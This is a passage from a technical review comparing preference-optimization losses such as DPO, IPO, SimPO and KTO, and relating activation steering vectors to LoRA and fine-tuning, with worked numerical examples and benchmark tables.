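The first gap is in the policy's implicit reward, and the second is in a separate reward model's score, multiplied by a scale η. A developer can choose the distance, the target gap, the number of responses and their source separately. Squared distance with a fixed target gives IPO. KL divergence between the corresponding preference probabilities gives DPO when the target gap is infinite, and conservative DPO when the target is 2.2, which corresponds to assuming that a label is right 90% of the time.

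This makes DPO's problem with unanimous labels easy to see. The framework fits SimPO less well. Sun and colleagues recover SimPO, for γ = 0, by using a reference "policy" whose log-probability is proportional to length, which they acknowledge isn't a valid probability distribution. Subtracting a constant per token is also not the same as dividing by the number of tokens. For example, two responses of 10 and 40 tokens that both average a log-probability of −1.5 per token tie under SimPO, but subtracting a reference of −2 per token gives them scores of 5 and 20.

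The experiments used a reward model with 340 billion parameters both to label the training pairs and to grade the results. In a first test, this grading clearly showed that training on prompts like the test prompts worked better than training on synthetic ones, while scores on MT-Bench were too noisy to show much. But such a test measures only how well an algorithm does by that particular reward model's scores, so it can't reveal whether the policy has found a flaw in the reward model.

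### What holds across the studies

When each method is tuned separately, other methods rarely beat DPO by much. *PORT* (2024) tuned four methods this way on GSM8K and got 58.9% for DPO, 56.4% for IPO, 55.4% for ORPO and 54.6% for KTO. Li's runs at 1.5B on the same benchmark put ORPO, IPO and KTO above DPO, so the order depends on the set-up. The main exception is SimPO, which led DPO by almost 5 points in a comparison by Zhao and colleagues. They trained on responses from the starting model itself, whereas Gorbatovski and colleagues used existing data from other models and found a lead of less than 1 point.

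Comparisons of DPO with KTO, another pointwise method, which Gorbatovski and colleagues did not test, give some support to the advantage of pairwise losses. DPO beat KTO in *PORT*, in both of Spangher and colleagues' tasks, in Zhao and colleagues' one-epoch comparison (38.0% to 35.6%) and in Li's 7B runs, although KTO was 2 points ahead at 1.5B. None of these tests isolates the form of the loss, because KTO also has its own reference point and weights.

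Small amounts of data often seem to be enough for most of the performance. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that 5 to 10% of their SFT data gave at least 95% of the final score after preference training. Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into Alignment*, tested DPO and its variants on 13 benchmarks and found that subsets of the training data often gave nearly the best performance.

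Li compares the DPO variants to GANs, image generators that learn by trying to fool a second network. Lucic and colleagues found in 2018 that most GAN variants did not outperform the original in a controlled evaluation. But they searched broadly over each variant's settings, so their work is a better precedent for Gorbatovski and colleagues' study than for Li's.

Word embeddings, which represent words as vectors, are an even closer parallel. In 2014, Levy and Goldberg showed that a popular neural method implicitly factorized a matrix of word co-occurrence statistics, much as older methods did explicitly. The neural method still seemed to perform better, but in 2015 Levy, Goldberg and Dagan traced much of its advantage to settings and preprocessing steps that the older methods lacked. When they transferred these to the older methods, as β was transferred to ORPO, most of the gap disappeared.

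## Steering and fine-tuning written as one operation on activations

Steering's main assumption also comes from work on word embeddings. Researchers found that directions in embedding space often correspond to attributes such as gender or tense. The *linear representation hypothesis* holds that language models likewise represent concepts, such as sentiment or truthfulness, as directions in their activations. If so, a developer could detect a concept by measuring how far an activation extends in its direction, and strengthen the concept by moving the activation further that way.

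*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) gave one name to reading and controlling a model's representations, and applied both to honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. It studied patterns across many neurons rather than lower-level mechanisms. A later survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), divides the field into representation reading, which locates a concept, and representation control, which uses it to change the model's output. In the talk *Improving AI Safety with Top-Down Interpretability*, Zou counts weights as well as activations as representations. The name therefore covers classifiers that don't change the model, vectors added to activations, and trained interventions.

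### From contrasting prompts to a vector

The most common recipe for a steering vector is contrastive activation addition. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, illustrates it with a test of impatience. A prompt offers a choice between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars in a week, labelled A and B. One copy of the prompt ends with the impatient answer and another with the patient one. Braun ran both through Llama 2-7B-Chat, recorded the 4,096 numbers that come out of layer 13 at the answer token, and subtracted the patient set from the impatient one. The steering vector is the average over $N=250$ such pairs:

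$$s=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[a(x_i,y_i^+)-a(x_i,y_i^-)\big],$$

where $a$ is the activation, $y_i^+$ the answer that shows the behaviour and $y_i^-$ the other one. During generation, the developer adds $\lambda s$ to the output of the same layer at every step. A positive λ should make the model more impatient and a negative one more patient.

A single pair would also capture irrelevant differences, such as the difference between the letters A and B. Averaging over pairs cancels this difference if the impatient answer is A as often as it is B. The average of the differences equals the difference between the two averages, so the method is also called difference-in-means.

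Other methods choose the direction differently. Linear artificial tomography, from Zou and colleagues, takes the differences between random pairs of activations, scales each to length 1 and picks the direction along which they vary most. The weights of a linear probe, a classifier that recognizes the concept, can also serve as the direction. Or a developer can train the vector itself using SFT, with all the model's weights frozen, so that adding the vector makes the desired responses more likely.

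### A good detector can be a poor steering vector

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared these methods on 500 concepts, using two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each concept had 144 training examples, half of them containing it. To measure steering, the study used a language model to give each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes it zero. The detection score is the chance that a text containing the concept ranks above one without it.

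| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, which trains one direction for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear artificial tomography | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Trained vector | 0.912 | 0.026 |

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns, without labels, to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few directions from a list of thousands.

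The linear probe detects concepts as well as difference-in-means does, but its steering score is less than half as high. This may happen because detecting a concept and steering it can require different directions. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is the strength of the concept plus the formality of the text, and the second is formality alone. The best detector subtracts the second number from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). Adding (1, 0) would strengthen the concept alone, but adding (1, −1) raises the concept by 2 and lowers formality by 1.

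Difference-in-means also scored far below LoRA. This may be because a fixed vector is too limited a change to the model, or because averaging is a poor way to choose the vector. Telling these explanations apart requires a description that covers both vectors and weight updates.

### The shared formula

*Why Steering Works* starts from a single linear layer, which turns an input $h$ into $Wh+b$. Changing the weights by $m_1\Delta W$ and the bias by $m_2\Delta b$ changes the output by

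$$\Delta h = m_1\,\Delta W\,h + m_2\,\Delta b,$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ set the strength. The framework describes three methods this way. The last column gives the number of values to train in a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs.

| Method | Change in the output | Trained values |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | $m\,\Delta b$ | 4,096 |
| LoRA of rank 8, where $\Delta W$ is a product of two thin matrices $BA$ | $m\,BA\,h$ | 65,536 |
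| Fine-tuning the layer | $m(\Delta W\,h+\Delta b)$ | 16.8 million |

The important difference is whether $\Delta h$, the change in the activation, depends on the input. Suppose a two-dimensional layer initially passes its input through unchanged. One developer adds the vector (0.5, 0.5) to the output. Another makes a rank-one weight update that adds the same vector multiplied by the input's first coordinate.

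| Input | Output with the fixed vector | Output with the rank-one update |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1.5, 0.5) | (1.5, 0.5) |
| (0, 1) | (0.5, 1.5) | (0, 1) |
| (−1, 0) | (−0.5, 0.5) | (−1.5, −0.5) |

The vector shifts every input equally. The weight update shifts (1, 0) by the same amount, leaves (0, 1) unchanged and shifts (−1, 0) in the opposite direction. Suppose the first coordinate measured how dangerous a request is, and the shift made refusal more likely. The weight update would then make the model more likely to refuse dangerous requests but not neutral ones, while the vector would make it more likely to refuse every request. Someone who tested only requests like (1, 0) would conclude that the two methods were the same.

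The equivalence between a steering vector and a bias also depends on which tokens the developer applies the vector to. In its original form, contrastive activation addition changes activations only at tokens after the user's prompt. A bias also changes activations at the prompt's tokens, which affect later tokens through attention.

### What the formula rules out

If $\Delta h$ may be any function of the input, the template fails the stringency test completely, because any change to a model fits it. Subtracting the old activation from the new one gives $\Delta h$. This works even for prompting, because extra text changes the activations of later tokens.

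*UniSteer* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how broad the category has become. It trains a separate network to edit activations according to a written description, such as "Be concise and harmless". The network moves an activation part of the way towards random noise using one description, then back using another. The shift depends on the activation, the layer, the token's position and the descriptions. It is still a $\Delta h$, but no fixed $\Delta W$ and $\Delta b$ can reproduce it in general.

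The restricted versions of the formula are more informative. A fixed vector shifts every input by the same amount in the same direction. A rank-8 update in a space of 4,096 dimensions can only produce shifts within 8 dimensions, and it doesn't shift inputs that lie in a subspace of at least 4,088 dimensions. These restrictions only apply to one layer at a time. If fine-tuning also changes earlier layers, the input to this layer changes too, and $\Delta h$ may no longer be a linear function of the old input plus a constant. The experiments in *Why Steering Works* avoid this problem by updating one type of layer at a chosen depth, so their "fine-tuning" is much narrower than the training that produces a chat model.

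### Measuring effect and damage on one scale

The framework's most useful product is two measurements that work for every method. Both use two opposite answers to the same prompt, such as a positive and a negative restaurant review. *Preference* is the log ratio of their probabilities. *Utility* is the log-odds of their combined probability, and should fall when the model starts producing nonsense.

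Suppose the model gives the positive review a probability of 6% and the negative one 2%. Preference is $\log 3 = 1.10$ and utility is $\log(0.08/0.92)=-2.44$. If steering changes the probabilities to 1.5% and 0.1%, preference rises to 2.71 and utility falls to −4.12. The model has become more positive but less likely to write either review. Utility also falls if the model switches to a third review that is just as good, which is a weakness of this measure.

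In tests on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, steering vectors, LoRA and one-layer fine-tuning produced similar curves for preference and utility as the strength $m$ varied. Preference rose almost linearly while $m$ was small, then levelled off. Utility was highest near $m=0$ and fell in both directions.

The proposed explanation is that normal activations lie near a low-dimensional surface, and later layers can't reliably process activations far from it. Let $D(m)$ be the fraction of this reliability that remains at steering strength $m$. Leaving out constants, preference is $\alpha m D(m)$, where $\alpha$ measures how well the vector matches the concept, and utility is proportional to $D(m)$. For example, if $\alpha=0.5$ and $D(m)=1/(1+m^2/100)$, then $D$ is 99%, 50% and 20% at strengths of 1, 10 and 20. Preference is 0.50, 2.5 and 2.0 at the same strengths, so steering too hard weakens the intended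 effect as well as utility.

Curves of this kind explained more than 95% of the variation in most settings. But the full formula has nine adjustable parameters for preference and eight for utility, with a separate decay function for each measure, so it could fit many smooth curves. Requiring one decay function to fit both measures would be a stronger test of the explanation.

The analysis also led to a training objective called SPLIT. It keeps both answers likely and uses a hinge loss, like the one in SLiC, to widen the gap between them. The table gives scores out of 2 on ten AxBench concepts. RePS is an earlier objective that trains on preferences.

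| How the change was chosen | Gemma: vector | Gemma: LoRA | Gemma: one layer | Qwen: vector | Qwen: LoRA | Qwen: one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 1.06 | – | – | 1.00 | – | – |
| SFT | 1.45 | 1.52 | 1.45 | 1.58 | 1.32 | 1.13 |
| RePS | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.64 | 1.64 | 1.40 | 1.42 |
| SPLIT | 1.65 | 1.64 | 1.62 | 1.65 | 1.64 | 1.43 |

Trained vectors do about as well as weight updates on Gemma and better on Qwen, while difference-in-means does much worse. On a separate test of psychopathic traits, where an unsteered model scores 50%, difference-in-means reached 53% and 55%, while trained vectors reached 88% to 99%. So for this kind of task, difference-in-means does poorly mostly because of how it chooses its vector.

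AxBench gave its own trained vector the lowest score. That vector was trained at one strength, but Wu and colleagues rescaled it for testing, which may have pushed it far beyond the range where it worked.

### Where to intervene

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, use the connection between weights and activations to decide where steering should act. Each block of a language model contains an attention layer and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), with skip connections that add each part's input back to its output. In most current models the MLP computes

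$$W_d\big(\phi(W_g h)\odot W_u h\big),$$

where φ is a non-linear function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

For small changes, shifting the MLP's input by $\Delta h$ changes the two inner products by $W_g\Delta h$ and $W_u\Delta h$. Fine-tuning changes them by $(\Delta W_g)h$ and $(\Delta W_u)h$, and adds a term from the change in $W_d$. Adila and colleagues conclude that steering before the MLP misses this last term, which steering after the MLP can supply.

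A one-dimensional example qualifies this conclusion. If all three weights are 1 and φ leaves its input unchanged, the output is $h^2$. Raising $W_d$ to 1.1 makes it $1.1h^2$. Shifting the input by $0.05h$ gives $(1.05h)^2=1.1025h^2$, which is almost the same. Steering before the MLP can therefore reproduce the "missing" term, but the shift must depend on the input: it is 0.05 when $h$ is 1 and 0.10 when $h$ is 2. Where steering is applied matters because practical methods limit this dependence.

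In every block, Adila and colleagues replace the activation $h$ after the last skip connection with $h+W_2W_1h$, where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are thin matrices. They intervene there because the MLP's output had only 40% to 70% of the magnitude of the block's output in a Llama model, and a shift after the skip connection can also account for changes to attention. They call this steering, but because the shift depends on $h$, it looks more like LoRA than a steering vector in the formula from *Why Steering Works*.

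They also tested a fixed vector in the same location. The table shows the average difference in accuracy from full fine-tuning, in percentage points, across six benchmarks of reasoning, mathematics and long inputs.

| Model | Fixed vector | Rank-1 adapter | Rank-8 adapter | LoRA, rank 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −2.6 | −2.8 | −0.2 | −2.2 |
| Gemma-3-1B | −4.7 | −1.5 | −0.7 | −1.7 |
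| Qwen3-4B | −3.4 | −2.4 | −0.9 | +0.8 |

The rank-8 adapter comes close to full fine-tuning while training 0.04% as many parameters. Fixed vectors do worse here than on AxBench concepts, likely because mentioning a concept requires a similar change on every prompt, while solving different problems requires different changes. LoRA is ahead on Qwen, although Adila and colleagues state that their method consistently outperforms it.

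Their results also don't show that the location causes the gains. ReFT, an earlier method, also acts on the stream of activations between blocks, and the researchers applied it at every layer with the same number of parameters. It still trailed full fine-tuning by 4.7 to 10.9 points on these three models. The form of the adapter more likely explains the gap.

### Training both kinds of change together

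Adila and colleagues also prove that weight updates and linear adapters can do different things. Suppose a block computes $x+F(x)$, where $F(x)=\max(0,x)$, and the goal is to output $|x|$. Reweighting the MLP's output gives $x+\alpha F(x)$, which is −1 at $x=-1$ for every α. An adapter after the skip connection multiplies the whole output by some β, which gives $2\beta$ at $x=1$ and $-\beta$ at $x=-1$. Neither change can make both outputs 1. Together, with $\alpha=-2$ and $\beta=-1$, they give

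$$-\big(x-2\max(0,x)\big)=|x|.$$

This depends on keeping $F$ fixed. Full fine-tuning could change $F(x)$ to $2\max(0,-x)$ and solve the problem alone.

In practice, LoRA and the adapter learned nearly the same changes when trained together. Adila and colleagues therefore forced the two modules' outputs into perpendicular subspaces. This constrained method scored higher than unconstrained joint training in seven of nine tests and tied in one. It used slightly more parameters than LoRA alone, and scored higher in five tests, tied in one and scored lower in three, including one by 5 points. The proof shows that joint training can represent more functions, but in these tests the gains from joint training were small and inconsistent.

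### Comparing methods by what they do for a user

*From Weights to Activations* rates methods on reliability, generalization, specificity, efficiency with computation and data, ease of combination, usability and reversibility, rather than comparing their formulas. The shared formula can hide differences in reversibility. A developer who adds a vector while the model runs can turn it off for a single user. Saving the same vector as a bias can produce identical outputs, but the developer can then no longer turn it off for just one user.

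The ratings summarize published findings and don't come from a common test. Vectors based on activation differences get a plus for reliability and a mixed mark for generalization. Prompting gets a mixed mark for both. The paper assumes only that approximately linear structure is common and stable enough for steering to work in practice, not that every concept is a direction. Whether this holds depends heavily on the behaviour.

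### When a behaviour acts like a direction

Braun studied 36 multiple-choice datasets, each about a different behaviour, such as impatience or willingness to manipulate people. Earlier work had found that steering helped on average for many of them but often had the opposite of the intended effect on individual prompts. Two properties of the training activations predicted which behaviours would respond reliably to steering.

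The first is *directional agreement*, the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and the individual differences it averages. Suppose one behaviour gives differences of (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5), and another gives (5, 0) and (−1, 0). Both have the steering vector (2, 0). The similarities are both 0.97 for the first behaviour but 1 and −1 for the second, where the vector points the wrong way for half the examples. The formula for $\Delta h$ gives the same result for both behaviours because their steering vectors are identical.

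The second is *separability*, the distance between the average positive and negative activations along the steering vector, divided by their spread. If both groups follow bell curves, a dividing line halfway between the two averages misclassifies 2% of examples at a separability of 4 and 31% at a separability of 1.

Both properties predicted larger effects and fewer prompts shifted in the wrong direction by steering. Developers can compute them from the training activations before steering anything, so they are an easy check. Most vectors changed little after about 150 training pairs, so more data won't necessarily fix a bad one. Seven wordings of the training prompts produced vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well.

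According to Braun, steering is unreliable when no single direction captures the behaviour well. The less steerable datasets also had smaller activation differences, so another possibility is that the model barely represents some behaviours at layer 13. Testing other layers and models could help separate these explanations.

Even a perfect linear representation wouldn't guarantee that a steering vector has the same effect on every prompt, because the later layers of the network aren't linear. In many of these datasets, the answer that shows the behaviour is A for some prompts and B for others. If the later layers were linear, a fixed vector would favour the same letter every time. For steering to work, those layers have to combine the vector with what A and B stand for in each prompt, and the result can vary between prompts.

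The linear assumption is safest for small shifts and for behaviours whose examples differ in a consistent direction with little overlap. It fails when the examples point in conflicting directions, or when the shift moves activations far from those the later layers normally receive.

### Later results on AxBench

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench was unfair to sparse autoencoders because it used automatically generated labels for their directions. They matched directions in Gemma-2-9B with the tags on posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums and kept the 50 best matches. With these labels, sparse autoencoders came close to AxBench's LoRA score on several forums but still scored below prompting.

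This shows that some of the directions are much better than AxBench suggested. It doesn't show that a sparse autoencoder can steer towards any concept a developer chooses, because Jørgensen and Hansen selected concepts that the autoencoder already represented well. The comparison with LoRA also uses LoRA's score on the original concepts, and LoRA might have scored higher with the new labels, as prompting did.

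A vector can also be consistent and still represent the wrong thing. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately took about 90% of their training examples from one group of topics. The score of a vector based on average activations fell by 46%, from 0.565 to 0.306. The vector mostly represented the topic, and its cosine similarity with the topic's direction reached 0.85.

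Their method, CCS, keeps only the directions along which examples of the target concept vary more than examples of other concepts. With the same skewed data, it scored 0.543. In the main experiments, it beat six other steering methods on three models and four benchmarks. On AxBench with Gemma-2-9B, CCS scored 0.84, difference-in-means 0.48, and the unsteered model 0.17. The unsteered model scored 0.50 in *Why Steering Works*, which used ten concepts, so scores from different AxBench studies are not directly comparable.

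Prompting still scored higher than CCS on AxBench, at 1.03. On the other three benchmarks, CCS beat prompting with the same model, by 89.4 to 76.7 on emotions, 82.4 to 70.4 on personality traits and 92.2 to 71.9 on truthfulness. Xenos and colleagues tuned CCS separately for each concept, while the prompt was one short instruction, so a more careful prompt might have narrowed these gaps.
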